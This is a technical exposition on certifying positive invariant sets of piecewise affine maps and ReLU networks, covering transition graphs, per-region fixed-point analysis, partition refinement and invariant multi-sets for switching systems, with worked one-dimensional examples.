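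The union S of the remaining regions is positive invariant. To prove this, take any state x in S, and let R_i be the remaining region that contains it. The successor f(x) lies in X, because otherwise i would have an edge to the outside node and the algorithm would have deleted i. So f(x) lies in some region R_j, and the graph has an edge from i to j. If the algorithm had deleted j, there would be a path from j to the outside node, and therefore also one from i, so the algorithm would have deleted i as well. Therefore R_j remains, and f(x) is in S.

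The same proof works with disturbances, and then S is robust positive invariant. It also works if the graph contains extra edges, since it only requires that every real transition has an edge. Extra edges can make S smaller, but the result may be wrong if an edge is missing.

If the regions are disjoint and every edge represents an actual transition, S is the largest invariant set made up of whole regions. Any other invariant set of whole regions has no edge leading out of it, so none of its regions has a path to the outside node, and the algorithm keeps them all. The MPI set can be larger because it may contain parts of regions.

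The example has the following graph:

| Region | Image | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| R1 = [0, 1) | [0, 0.5) | R1 |
| R2 = [1, 2) | [0.5, 2.5) | R1, R2, R3 |
| R3 = [2, 3) | (2, 2.5] | R3 |
| R4 = [3, 4] | [2, 5] | R3, R4, outside |

The first round marks R4. The second marks nothing, because no other region has an edge to R4. The union of R1, R2 and R3, which is [0, 3), is therefore invariant. Contraction never reaches an invariant set in this example. The graph method finds one in two rounds, but that set excludes the safe states between 3 and 3.5.

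### Regions that may recur and regions passed through once

Two nodes belong to the same strongly connected component if a path leads from each to the other. Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all components in time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. A trajectory that leaves a component can never return, because a path back would make the two components one. There are finitely many components, so every trajectory that stays in X eventually remains in a single component.

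If a component consists of one region without an edge to itself, every trajectory passes through that region at most once. In all other components, trajectories may return to a region or stay in it for several steps. A fixed point in R_i produces an edge from i to itself, and every periodic trajectory lies within one component.

An edge from a region to itself means that some step starts and ends in that region, which is called an endogenous transition. It does not imply that any trajectory stays there forever. With the rule x + 0.3 on [0, 1), some states remain in the region for a step, but every trajectory leaves within four steps.

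In the example, each region is a separate component with an edge to itself. R1 and R3 have no edges to other regions, so each is invariant. Up to endpoints, they are also the seeds [0, 1) and [2, 3) for expansion. More generally, any component other than the outside node is an invariant set and a possible seed if it has no edges to other components. A trajectory can stay in R2 for any number of steps, but every state in R2 except the fixed point 1.5 eventually moves to R1 or R3. If [1.75, 2) were a separate region, its only edge would go to R3, and trajectories would pass through it once.

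Yordanov and Belta's model of a genetic toggle switch has a similar structure. Two genes inhibit each other, and the concentrations of their proteins are the two state variables. The model has nine rectangular regions. Two of them each contain a stable equilibrium, and each of these two regions corresponds to one position of the switch. Both are invariant under their own rules, so a trajectory that enters either one stays there.

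Components also give an outer bound on the MPI set. A trajectory that stays in X forever follows an infinite path through finitely many regions, so it must eventually reach a cycle, which may be a single edge from a region to itself. A region with no path to a cycle therefore contains no safe state. In the example, this test removes nothing because every region has an edge to itself. The graph shows that the MPI set contains [0, 3) and lies within [0, 4].

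Systems with a freely chosen input need a different deletion rule. *An efficient implementation of graph-based invariant set algorithm* (2022) covers the state space of a nonlinear system with boxes and draws edges for all allowed inputs. An edge to the outside node doesn't justify deleting a box, because a controller may be able to choose another input that keeps the state inside. One can delete only the boxes from which no infinite path stays inside. The remaining boxes approximate the largest control invariant set, but an edge from a box does not prove that every state in it has a suitable input.

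### Why deleted regions may still be safe

A region can contain both safe and unsafe states, but the algorithm must keep or delete it whole. R4 has an edge to the outside node because of its states above 11/3, so the algorithm deletes all of R4, including the fixed point 3.5 and the states below it. Splitting R4 or analysing it separately can recover some of these states.

The size of the loss depends on where the regions lie. If the allowed states are restricted to [2.2, 3.4], the two regions are [2.2, 3) and [3, 3.4]. Each contains a state that moves below 2.2, so the algorithm deletes both, even though the MPI set is not empty.

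A path in the graph may also correspond to no trajectory. Consider the original example with disturbances of up to 0.1 in either direction. The regions now have these edges:

- R1 to R1 and outside, since a disturbance can push the state 0 below 0;
- R2 to R1, R2 and R3;
- R3 to R2 and R3, since states near 3 can move to just below 2;
- R4 to R2, R3, R4 and outside.

The algorithm marks R1 and R4 in the first round, R2 in the second and R3 in the third, leaving no regions. It deletes R3 because the graph contains a path from R3 to R2, then to R1 and outside, but no trajectory follows that path. A state that moves from R3 to R2 lands between 1.9 and 2, and its next state lies between 2.2 and 2.6, back in R3. All of R3 is safe because it lies inside the largest robust positive invariant set, [1.6, 3.45].

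This happens because each edge in a path may depend on a different state. The edge from R3 to R2 requires a state that arrives near 2, while the edge from R2 to R1 requires one near 1. *An efficient implementation of graph-based invariant set algorithm* relates paths to ε-orbits, which are sequences where each state may differ from the true next state by up to ε. Following a path may require moving the state across a region at each step, so ε can be as large as the widest region. This error is small when the regions are small boxes, but the linear regions of a neural network can be large.

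Yordanov and Belta state that every trajectory of the system produces a path in the graph, so a property that holds for all paths also holds for all trajectories. The converse holds if all states within each region have the same possible successor regions. In a system without disturbances, each region then has exactly one outgoing edge. R1 and R3 meet this condition in the undisturbed example, but R2 and R4 do not. Splitting regions can bring a graph closer to meeting the condition, but for some systems no finite partition meets it in every region.

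An edge also does not show how many states make the transition. In *Transition probabilities for piecewise affine models of genetic networks*, Chaves, Farcot and Gouzé address this by assigning probabilities to the transitions. In the example, one third of R4 moves to R3, one third stays in R4 and one third leaves X. The third that stays is stretched evenly over all of R4, so the same proportions apply at the next step, and eventually half of R4 leaves X. This agrees with the MPI set ending at 3.5. In most systems the states do not spread evenly over the regions they enter, so multiplying such probabilities gives only an estimate, and even an exact probability would not identify which states are safe.

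### The ReLU Transition Graph is an adjacency graph

*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (Dhayalkar, 2025) uses a very similar name for a different object, an undirected graph whose nodes are the linear regions of a network. Its edges join regions that share a face, which Dhayalkar identifies with regions whose activation patterns differ in exactly one neuron. "Transition" here refers to a neuron switching on or off as the input crosses a face. The paper does not treat the network as a dynamical system, and the network's output can have a different dimension from its input. *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (Dhayalkar, 2025) keeps the definition and uses the graph to study how well networks generalise to new data.

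Despite its name, the ReLU Transition Graph is an adjacency graph, and it cannot replace the directed graph in the deletion algorithm. Dhayalkar proves that it is connected, so if the algorithm treated its edges as possible movements, a single region with an edge to the outside node would cause it to delete every region. In the example, the adjacency graph is the chain R1–R2–R3–R4. It has an edge between R3 and R4 because the two regions meet at 3, although no state in R3 ever moves to R4.

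In discrete time, adjacency is also unsuitable for deciding which pairs of regions to test. Let f(x) = x + 2 on [0, 1), f(x) = 3 on [1, 2) and f(x) = x + 1 on [2, 3], with [0, 3] as the allowed states. This map is continuous, so a ReLU network can represent it. The first region moves directly into the third, and almost all states in the third leave [0, 3] in the next step. A test restricted to neighbours finds no edges from the first region, so the algorithm would wrongly certify it as invariant. Every state has a successor, so a node without outgoing edges is a sign that the graph is incomplete.

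TuLiP's *Finite State Abstraction of LTI Systems*, the documentation of a toolbox for designing controllers, describes a setting that checks transitions only between neighbouring regions, or between neighbours of neighbours. In controller design, omitting a transition only removes a move that the controller could choose. When certifying a fixed closed loop, however, the state could leave the set through an omitted transition, and the proof would not account for it.

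In continuous time the two graphs are more closely related, because a trajectory has to cross the boundary between regions. An edge from one region to its neighbour requires a point on their shared face where the velocity points into the neighbour. A linear program can also check this condition. The edge's direction still matters, since trajectories may be able to cross a face in only one direction.

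Identifying adjacency with a change in one neuron also has exceptions in networks with more than one hidden layer. Take a single input x, two first-layer neurons relu(x) and relu(x+10), and a second-layer neuron whose input is

2 relu(x) − relu(x+10) + 9.

For x above −10, this equals |x| − 1. The regions (−10, −1) and (1, ∞) have patterns that differ only in the first neuron, but the interval from −1 to 1 separates them. Dhayalkar built the graph by joining patterns that differ in one neuron and then checked that the graph joins such patterns, so the experiment could not reveal this problem.

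In the experiments, Dhayalkar also found the regions by sampling 100,000 grid points in a two-dimensional input space. For the largest networks, with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, the sampled graph had 4.4 separate parts on average, although the full graph should be connected. Dhayalkar attributes this to sampling too sparsely. An invariance proof has to account for every region that a trajectory can enter, whereas missing regions may be acceptable when estimating general properties of a network.

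## Analysing each region separately and joining the results

In the example on [0, 4], the graph method deletes all of R4, although every state up to 3.5 is safe. Analysing each region separately before considering movement between regions can recover many such states.

### Local analysis first, then the graph

Benlaoukli and colleagues proposed this approach in their 2009 paper on the transition graph. They object that the usual methods treat the whole state space at once, whether they iterate on sets or use level sets of a Lyapunov function (an energy-like function that decreases along trajectories). This makes the computations very demanding, and it is unclear when the resulting sets are finitely determined. They therefore study each region separately, following only its endogenous transitions over infinite time. This gives clear conditions for finite determination, at least locally. A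 transition graph then accounts for movement between regions.

A year earlier, Benlaoukli and colleagues used such a local analysis only to obtain a seed for expansion. Benlaoukli's thesis, *Geometric methods for the construction of invariant sets*, presents the graph construction as a third technique alongside expansion and contraction. All three require geometric comparisons with the original allowed set, which become computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows. The thesis uses interval analysis to reduce this computation.

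The two-stage plan and the reasons for it come from Benlaoukli and colleagues. The proofs and joining rule below fill in the plan with standard arguments and may differ from theirs in detail.

### States that never leave their region

Write f_i(x) = A_i x + c_i for the rule of region R_i. Let O_i be the set of states in R_i that stay in R_i forever under this rule. After k steps the state is

f_i^k(x) = A_i^k x + (A_i^(k−1) + … + A_i + I) c_i,

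so O_i consists of all x with H_i f_i^k(x) ≤ K_i for every k ≥ 0. These inequalities are linear in x, which makes O_i convex. It is also positive invariant for the whole PWA system, because a trajectory that stays in R_i only ever uses the rule f_i.

One can compute O_i by contraction within R_i. Let P_k be the polyhedron of states that stay in R_i for at least k steps. For each row of H_i, a linear program maximises the corresponding entry of H_i f_i^(k+1)(x) over P_k. If no maximum exceeds its limit in K_i, then P_k = O_i and the computation stops. Otherwise, adding the violated inequalities to P_k gives P_(k+1). If R_i has m faces, each step needs m linear programs and adds at most m inequalities to a single polyhedron, so the number of polyhedra does not grow. The regions do not depend on each other at this stage, so a program can process them in parallel.

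### Regions with a stable fixed point inside

Suppose R_i is bounded, the fixed point p of its rule lies in the interior of R_i, and all eigenvalues of A_i have magnitude below one. The rule is linear in coordinates centred at p, so Gilbert and Tan's theorem applies. O_i is therefore finitely determined and contains a neighbourhood of p. If the contraction stops after K steps, every state of R_i outside O_i leaves R_i within K steps, since P_K contains only states in O_i.

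The number of iterations tends to grow as the eigenvalues approach one. *On maximal positive invariant set computation for rank-deficient linear systems* (Gheorghe, Ioan and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers for the same two-dimensional plant. The computation takes three iterations with closed-loop eigenvalues 0.48 and 0.83, and seven with 0.7 and 0.95. The controllers also give different constraints on the state, so the eigenvalues may not explain the whole difference.

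Finite determination can fail without these conditions:

- The fixed point may repel. In R4 the rule triples the distance from 3.5, so P_k is the interval of radius 0.5·3^(−k) around 3.5. These intervals shrink to O_4 = {3.5} but never reach it.
- An eigenvalue may have magnitude exactly one. If the rule rotates a square about its centre by an irrational fraction of a full turn, O_i is the inscribed disc, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes.
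- The fixed point may lie on the boundary. Take the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the rule that sends (x1, x2) to (x1/2, x2/4). Every state with x1 < 0 eventually leaves, but P_k always contains the point (−2^(−k), −1), so the contraction never stops.

If a ReLU network has no constant terms, its linear regions are cones that meet at the origin, and the origin is a fixed point on the boundary of every region (unless there is only one). But a boundary fixed point does not always cause trouble. In the running example, 0 lies on the boundary of R1, but R1 maps into itself, so the contraction stops immediately.

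### Regions without a fixed point

If R_i is closed and bounded and contains no fixed point of its rule, then O_i is empty, and there is a number K such that every trajectory leaves R_i within K steps.

To prove that O_i is empty, assume that a trajectory x(0), x(1), … stays in R_i forever, and let a_k be the average of its first k states. This average lies in R_i because R_i is convex. Applying an affine rule to an average gives the average of the successors, so all but two terms cancel in

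f_i(a_k) − a_k = (x(k) − x(0))/k.

The right-hand side tends to zero because R_i is bounded. Since R_i is also closed, some subsequence of the averages converges to a point of R_i. This point must be a fixed point, which contradicts the assumption.

The common number of steps follows from compactness. The sets P_k are closed, bounded and nested. If none of them were empty, they would have a point in common, and that point would belong to O_i. So some P_K is empty.

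*How Fast Can You Escape a Compact Polytope?* (D'Costa, Lefaucheux et al., 2020) proves the same equivalence between a trapped trajectory and a fixed point, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead of averages. Solving one linear program then determines whether R_i contains a fixed point, which is an x satisfying both A_i x + c_i = x and H_i x ≤ K_i.

They also bound the number of steps. Their bound is exponential in the number of bits needed to write down the system and doubly exponential in the dimension. A direct argument gives a smaller bound that one can compute for each region. The displacements f_i(x) − x over all x in R_i form a polytope that does not contain zero. A hyperplane therefore separates the polytope from zero, which means that some vector h and some δ > 0 satisfy

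h·(f_i(x) − x) ≥ δ for every x in R_i.

Every step from a state in R_i thus increases h·x by at least δ. If w is the difference between the largest and smallest values of h·x on R_i, a trajectory can take at most w/δ steps within R_i before leaving. A linear program finds a suitable h, and standard estimates for the size of its solution show that w/δ is at most exponential in a polynomial of the dimension and the number of bits. The worst case is higher for regions with curved boundaries. For closed and bounded sets described by polynomial inequalities, D'Costa, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2022) show in *Bounding the Escape Time of a Linear Dynamical System* that a doubly exponential bound is tight.

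The region has to be closed. The half-open interval (3.5, 4] contains no fixed point of R4's rule, and every state in it leaves, but states close to 3.5 take arbitrarily long to do so. The search for fixed points in a half-open region should therefore cover the region's closure.

Small errors in the model can also change the result. Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, calls an instance robust if all sufficiently small perturbations leave the answer unchanged. For an affine rule on a bounded region, a trajectory can stay robustly only if the fixed point is in the interior and all eigenvalues have magnitude below one. Otherwise an arbitrarily small change to A_i or c_i can make it leave. In the example, the point 3.5 belongs to the MPI set, but a slight error in the offset in R4 would be enough to remove it.

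### Joining regions in the order of the graph

Let M_i be the safe part of R_i, meaning the states of R_i that belong to the MPI set. A state in R_i is safe if it never leaves R_i, or if it leaves into the safe part of another region. For a state that leaves R_i for R_j at step k, the conditions are

H_i f_i^m(x) ≤ K_i for m = 0, …, k−1, and f_i^k(x) ∈ M_j.

If M_j is a finite union of polyhedra, so is the set of states that satisfy both conditions. M_i is the union of O_i and these sets over all exit times k and all successors j of region i in the graph.

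This rule works directly if the graph has no cycles apart from edges from a region to itself. The computation starts with the regions that lead to no other region, for which M_i = O_i, and works backwards. Every trajectory visits each region at most once, though it may stay there for many steps, so the union of the M_i is exactly the MPI set. The computation is finite if every region has either a stable fixed point in its interior or no fixed point, because any trajectory that leaves such a region does so within a known number of steps.

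The example with allowed states [2.2, 3.4], where the graph method keeps nothing, shows how much this can recover. The local analysis gives the following:

- In [2.2, 3), the fixed point 7/3 is stable and interior. One contraction step gives O = [2.2, 2.6], and all other states of the region leave the allowed set at once.
- The region [3, 3.4] contains no fixed point, so no state stays there. The state falls by 7 − 2x at each step, which is at least 0.2, and the region has width 0.4, so every trajectory leaves within three steps. In fact two are enough.

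The graph has an edge from [3, 3.4] to [2.2, 3) but none back. Only the states in [3.067, 3.2] enter [2.2, 2.6] after one step, and only those in [3.356, 3.4] enter it after two. These two intervals and [2.2, 2.6] make up the whole MPI set, the same three pieces that contraction produces.

Joining the results can still require many polyhedra. If a region has exit times up to K and the safe parts of its successors consist of M polyhedra in total, its own safe part may need about K·M polyhedra, and the factors K for successive regions multiply along a path. But regions not connected by a path do not increase each other's count.

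### Cycles of regions

When the graph has a cycle through several regions, there is no last region to start from. A trajectory may also stay in the allowed set forever without staying in any one region, so the sets O_i can miss most of the safe states.

One example has allowed states [0, 1], with f(x) = 3x up to 1/2 and f(x) = 3 − 3x above it. This map is continuous, and two ReLU neurons can represent it. The local analysis finds only one state that stays in each half, 0 in the lower half and 3/4 in the upper, and both are fixed points. The state 0.3 is also safe, because it moves to 0.9 and back. The first step removes the middle third of the interval, and each later step removes the middle third of every remaining piece. The MPI set is therefore the Cantor set, which has uncountably many points but contains no interval, so it is not a finite union of polyhedra.

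Simple cycles can still be analysed locally. If trajectories can only alternate between R_i and R_j, two steps form a single affine map, f_j(f_i(x)), on the polyhedron of states x in R_i with f_i(x) in R_j. The results about fixed points apply to this combined map, and its fixed points lie on periodic trajectories of the original system. In the Cantor example, the combined map is 3 − 9x, with fixed point 0.3. But when several cycles share a region, trajectories can follow them in any order, and there may be infinitely many combined maps to check.

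One then has to return to set iteration, but only within a strongly connected component. The safe parts of all regions downstream are already known, so contraction can start from the union of the component's regions and remove each state whose successor is neither in the current set nor in a safe part downstream. Contraction may still fail to stop, as in the Cantor example. Alternatively, expansion can start from the sets O_i and the safe parts downstream.

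Expansion works well for the original example with disturbances of up to 0.1, in which R2 and R3 form a cycle. The local analysis of R3 must now keep the state in R3 for every disturbance, which gives O_3 = [2, 2.8]. One expansion step from O_3 adds [1.8, 2) and some states in R4, and the next adds the rest of R3, which the graph method had deleted. With disturbances, a state can have successors in several regions, and it is safe only if all its successors are safe.

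### Cutting R4 at its fixed point

The undisturbed example on [0, 4] has no cycles between regions, but two of its fixed points repel:

| Region | States that stay forever | Where the other states go |
|---|---|---|
| R1 = [0, 1) | all | – |
| R2 = [1, 2) | 1.5 | R1 from below 1.5, R3 from above |
| R3 = [2, 3) | all | – |
| R4 = [3, 4] | 3.5 | R3 from below 3.5, outside from above |

An algorithm that lists exits by their exit time would not finish here, because states just below 3.5 take arbitrarily long to reach R3.

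Cutting R4 at 3.5 avoids the list. The lower piece, [3, 3.5], maps onto [2, 3.5], so its only edges go to R3 and to itself. The upper piece, (3.5, 4], maps onto (3.5, 5], so its edges go to itself and to the outside node. The deletion algorithm now removes only the upper piece and certifies [0, 3.5], which is the whole MPI set.

In higher dimensions, left eigenvectors provide similar cuts. A left eigenvector of A_i is a row vector v with v A_i = λv. If λ is real and not equal to one, define

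y(x) = v·x + v·c_i/(λ − 1).

Applying f_i multiplies y by λ, so y(f_i(x)) = λ y(x) regardless of the other coordinates. For R4, v = 1 and λ = 3, and y = x − 3.5 is the signed distance from 3.5.

If λ > 1, y keeps its sign and |y| grows. Every state with y ≠ 0 in a bounded region must then leave the region without first crossing the hyperplane y = 0. *On the Complexity of the Escape Problem for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) uses the same fact for linear maps, where a trajectory with a non-zero component along an eigenvalue of magnitude above one is unbounded and so leaves any bounded set. The half-spaces y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 therefore cut R_i into two pieces whose states may leave for different regions, and we can treat these pieces separately in the graph.

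The cut also helps when λ lies between zero and one, since the sign of y is again constant. In the triangle above, x1 is such a coordinate, and cutting along x1 = 0 gives a piece with x1 ≥ 0 that maps into itself, so the contraction there stops at once. If λ is negative, the state changes sides at every step and the cut does not separate the trajectories. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the state rotates and there is no real left eigenvector to cut along.

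Even a suitable cut does not guarantee that the MPI set has finitely many pieces. The cut in the example works because the lower piece leads only to R3, which is entirely safe. If the allowed states were [2.2, 4] instead, only [2.2, 2.6] would be safe in R3, and the safe states of R4 below 3.5 would be those that eventually land in that interval. These states form the intervals [3.067, 3.2], [3.356, 3.4], [3.452, 3.467] and so on, each a third as long and a third as far from 3.5 as the one before. The MPI set then has infinitely many pieces, so no finite partition can represent it exactly. Stopping after any number of pieces still gives an invariant set, because each interval moves into the previous one.

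### One region in continuous time

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2009), in *Characterization of Backward Reachable Set and Positive Invariant Set in Polytopes*, solve the corresponding problem for a continuous-time system dx/dt = Ax + a on a single polytope. They assume that A is invertible, which gives the system exactly one equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is not on the polytope's boundary.

As in discrete time, every trajectory leaves the polytope in finite time if the equilibrium is outside it. If the equilibrium is inside, the largest invariant set in the polytope's interior lies in the stable subspace through the equilibrium. The eigenvectors and generalised eigenvectors for eigenvalues with negative real part span this subspace, together with the ordinary eigenvectors for eigenvalues with zero real part. The invariant set is convex because a weighted average of two trajectories is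 itself a trajectory, and it stays in the polytope if they both do. The same argument shows that O_i is convex.

Wu and colleagues then determine which face each of the other states leaves through. On a face with outward normal n, a trajectory leaves immediately where n·(Ax + a) is positive. Where it is zero, the velocity is tangent to the face, and these points form a lower-dimensional polytope. Following this polytope's corners backwards in time and taking their convex hull at each instant traces out a surface inside the original polytope. These surfaces separate states that leave through different parts of the boundary from each other and from the invariant set.

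In one example, the polytope is the cube with all three coordinates between −2 and 2, and the equilibrium is (1, 1, 1). The eigenvalues are 0.1218 and −0.0040 ± 0.1811i. Because of the positive eigenvalue, the invariant set lies in a plane, where two spiral curves separate it from the states that leave. It has zero volume, so an arbitrarily small disturbance can push a trajectory off it. Its boundary is curved, so unlike a finitely determined O_i, it cannot be described exactly by finitely many linear inequalities.

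Wu and colleagues do not extend the method to a full PWA system. The set of states that leave a region through a given face is generally not convex, which makes it difficult to continue the analysis in the next region, and they know of no general condition that ensures convexity. In discrete time, the states that leave a region for a given polyhedron at a given step form a polyhedron. This makes the results easier to join, although the number of pieces can grow.

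### Regions with a singular matrix

In a ReLU network, the rank of A_i is at most the number of active neurons in any hidden layer, so a region where only three neurons of some layer are active maps all its states into a set of at most three dimensions. Gheorghe and colleagues use this kind of drop in dimension to simplify computing the MPI set for a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k). They were motivated by controller design, where standard methods can place some closed-loop eigenvalues at zero.

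They use a Schur decomposition, a change to orthogonal coordinates in which A becomes block triangular. It splits the state into two parts, y1 and y2:

y1(k+1) = S11 y1(k) + S12 y2(k), y2(k+1) = S22 y2(k).

All zero eigenvalues belong to S22, so some power of it is zero. If q is the smallest such power, y2 is zero after q steps, and y1 then evolves under S11 alone. The MPI set consists of the states that satisfy the constraints at steps 0 to q−1 and whose y1 at step q lies in the MPI set of the smaller system. Most of the iteration therefore takes place in fewer dimensions. Gheorghe and colleagues' general formula is off by one, because they assume that power p+1 of S22 is zero but drop y2 at step p. Using q in both places corrects the formula.

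For a system with six state variables and three zero eigenvalues, the reduced problem has three dimensions and takes three iterations, and the whole computation takes 0.4 seconds. For a chain of ten masses joined by springs, with twenty state variables, the method describes the MPI set with 704 inequalities, while the standard method uses 1,496. The two counts are for different controllers and therefore different sets, so comparing them does not show the effect of the algorithm alone.

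The reduction carries over to O_i when R_i has a fixed point, since moving the origin to that point makes the rule linear. For ordinary polyhedra, the reduction improves efficiency and numerical accuracy but is not required, because their predecessor sets can be computed without an inverse. Gheorghe and colleagues also treat constrained zonotopes, which describe a set as the image of a box whose coordinates satisfy linear equations. The standard recursion for these sets uses the inverse of A, so it needs such a reduction when A is singular.

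## Splitting regions and using longer paths when the graph is too coarse

Local analysis recovers safe states without changing the regions. One can also refine the graph by splitting its nodes, attaching a smaller set of states to each node, or replacing the regions with a grid of small cells.

### Two merged regions that certify nothing

If we merge R1 and R2 of the example map into one node, P = [0, 2), and R3 and R4 into another, Q = [2, 4], each node contains two affine rules, and an edge exists if either rule produces the transition. The map sends P onto [0, 2.5) and Q onto [2, 5], so P has edges to P and Q, while Q has edges to Q and outside. The deletion algorithm marks Q in the first round and P in the second, so it certifies no invariant set, although the MPI set is [0, 3.5].

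No trajectory follows the path from P through Q to the outside. States that move from P to Q land in [2, 2.5), the next step takes them to (2.25, 2.5], and they stay in [2, 2.5] from then on. In Q, only states above 3.5 leave.

### Splitting nodes by their predecessors

A natural way to remove such paths is to separate states that move to different nodes. Splitting a node B by a node C replaces B with B ∩ Pre(C) and B \ Pre(C). The procedure repeats this for all pairs of nodes, including the outside node, until nothing changes. The partition is then stable, meaning that for any two nodes B and C, either every state of B moves into C or none does.

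Without disturbances, each node then has one outgoing edge, so the deletion algorithm removes exactly the unsafe states and the remaining nodes form the whole MPI set. Such a partition relates states that share a node, and computer scientists call this relation a bisimulation.

*Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (Pola and Di Benedetto, 2012) gives a small example with a stable partition. The rule is x + 1 on [−3, 0) and x − 1 on [0, 3). One round of splitting gives [−3, −1), [−1, 0), [0, 1) and [1, 3), and a second gives six intervals of length one. The rule maps each of these exactly onto another, so the partition is stable.

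For P and Q, splitting never ends. The first round cuts P at 1.75 and Q at 11/3, and the second adds cuts at 1.625 and 3.556. After k rounds, the largest pieces are

[0, 1.5 + 0.5·2^(−k)) and [2, 3.5 + 0.5·3^(−k)].

The second piece still contains both the states near 2 that P leads to and some states that leave after k+1 steps. Every piece therefore has a path to the outside, and the algorithm certifies nothing, no matter how many rounds it runs.

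This map has no finite stable partition. If one existed with M nodes, every trajectory that leaves would do so within M steps, because a path with only one way to continue cycles forever once it repeats a node. But however large M is, states close enough above 3.5 take more than M steps to leave. Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems*, note that the splitting algorithm does not terminate in general, which fits with the undecidability of reachability for PWA systems.

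However, an invariance proof does not require a stable partition. Cutting Q at 3 is enough to certify [0, 3), because [2, 3) maps into itself and P leads only to P and [2, 3). Cutting Q at 3.5 instead certifies [0, 3.5]. Splitting by predecessors finds neither cut when it starts from P and Q. When it starts from the four linear regions, it certifies [0, 3.5 − 0.5·3^(−k)) after k rounds. These intervals have the same upper ends as those obtained by expansion from [2, 3]. The disadvantages of merging linear regions can therefore outweigh the benefit of a smaller graph.

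Pola and Di Benedetto alternate splitting by predecessors with an ordinary subdivision that shrinks every cell by a fixed factor. They warn that this may miss an existing stable partition, because the extra cuts ignore how states move. They also prove that the graph has a path within one cell diameter of every trajectory. This bound does not limit paths that no trajectory follows. In the example, a cell with 3.5 in its interior has a path to the outside, however small the cell is.

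### A case where splitting ends

Splitting ends if every step brings the state closer to a target by a fixed factor. Aydin Gol and colleagues prove this for systems that switch between stable linear rules. They assume there is a matrix L for which every rule multiplies V(x), the largest absolute entry of Lx, by at most ρ < 1. The sets where V stays below a given level are then invariant polytopes.

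They keep a small polytope of this kind, D, as a single node and cut the space around it into slices, with each level 1/ρ times the previous one. Every step from a slice lands in D or in a slice closer to it. The algorithm works outwards and splits each slice only by pieces that are already final, so it finishes in one pass. In their example, ρ is 0.94 and the levels run from 5.063 to 10, which gives eleven slices. *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2012) contains the corresponding result for a single linear system.

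D must have positive size because a trajectory may take infinitely many steps to reach the origin. The argument also works for a PWA map that has such a function V. But V already gives invariant sets, so the stable partition is useful mainly for more detailed questions, such as which states reach D without touching an obstacle.

### One set per node

A different approach keeps the nodes P and Q but considers only part of each. A multi-set assigns a set S^i to every node i. It is invariant if, for each edge from i to j, the edge's map sends S^i into S^j. In a PWA system, only the states that land in R_j follow the edge to j, so the condition becomes

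f(S^i) ∩ R_j ⊆ S^j for every edge from i to j,

and no state of S^i may move outside.

Let S^P be all of P. The states in Q reached from P in one step are [2, 2.5), so S^Q must contain them. Their image, (2.25, 2.5], adds only the point 2.5, and the next image adds nothing. With S^Q = [2, 2.5], all the conditions hold, so [0, 2.5] is invariant. When each S^i lies in its own region, as here, an invariant multi-set is an ordinary invariant set divided along the region boundaries.

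Multi-sets offer more when nodes carry information beyond the state's current region. Consider again the four linear regions with disturbances of up to 0.1, where the graph method deleted everything because of the path from R3 through R2 and R1 to the outside. Let each node record the previous region as well as the current one:

- States that arrive in R2 from R3 always return to R3 at the next step, so the node for this pair has no edge to R1.
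- States that arrive in R3 from R2 or R3 lie in [2, 2.6], and all their successors lie in R3.

No path that starts in R3 now leads outside, so one step of history is enough to certify all of R3.

Recording the previous node does not solve the problem with P and Q. It removes the path P, Q, outside but leaves P, Q, Q, outside, since states that arrive in Q from Q can lie anywhere in Q. Recording two previous nodes removes that path too but leaves P, Q, Q, Q, outside. A trajectory can stay in Q for any number of steps, so no fixed length of history is enough, but using the smaller set S^Q solves the problem immediately.

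### Switching that follows a graph

*Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems* (Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers, 2017) developed multi-sets for linear systems with disturbances, x(t+1) = A_σ x(t) + w(t). A given graph determines which matrices may follow each other, and the state does not affect the switching.

In the smallest example, each step multiplies a number by −2 or by 0.25. Node 1 has an edge to itself with factor 0.25 and an edge to node 2 with factor −2. The only edge from node 2 returns to node 1 with factor 0.25. The system is stable because the factor −2 never applies twice in a row. Yet its only bounded invariant set is {0}, because a single set must remain invariant from every starting node. If it contains x, it must also contain −2x, 4x and so on. The multi-set with S^1 = [−0.5, 0.5] and S^2 = [−1, 1] is invariant, as one can check edge by edge.

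To compute the maximal invariant multi-set, Athanasopoulos and colleagues contract the sets at all nodes together. The set at node j starts as the constraint set X_j. Each iteration replaces it with the states of X_j that every outgoing edge maps into the current set at the edge's end node, whatever the disturbance. If the constraint sets are convex polyhedra, the set at each node remains a single convex polyhedron, so the number of polyhedra does not grow.

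The iteration provably stops after finitely many steps if every permitted sequence of matrices shrinks the state exponentially and the smallest invariant multi-set lies in the interior of the constraints. The proof also assumes that the graph is strongly connected and that the constraint and disturbance sets are convex and bounded, with the origin in their interiors. It gives an upper bound on the number of iterations in advance, but the bound can be loose. For a four-node model of failures in a control loop, the bound is about 200 iterations, but the computation stopped after eight.

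The product lift is one of two graph transformations that use longer paths. Each of its edges stands for T consecutive steps. One first computes the states that satisfy the constraints at times 0, T, 2T and so on, and then imposes the constraints at the times in between. If ordinary contraction on a single linear system takes up to k iterations, the lifted computation takes about k/T, plus T − 1 for the times in between. The total is smallest, at about 2√k, when T is near √k. For a controlled chain of three integrators, Athanasopoulos and colleagues used T = 27 and needed 7 + 26 = 33 iterations instead of 164. They don't report running times for this comparison.

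In the path-dependent lift, each node records the last P steps taken in the graph. The smallest invariant set at an original node is the union of the smallest sets at all lifted nodes that end there, so a few convex sets can approximate a non-convex one. The lift does not change the maximal sets. They are the same for every history that ends at a given node because future switching depends only on the current node. In a PWA system, however, history helps to locate the state within its region, which is why it helped with R3.

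One can also shrink the graph by keeping only a set of nodes that every sufficiently long path must visit. For a system with two modes that must stay in each for at least ten steps, this reduces the graph from 20 nodes to two, with edges that stand for sequences of steps. In general, the reduced graph gives only an outer bound on the maximal sets, because it leaves out the constraints at the omitted nodes. For such limits on how long a mode lasts, Athanasopoulos and colleagues show how to recover the exact sets.

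### What is lost when switching ignores the state

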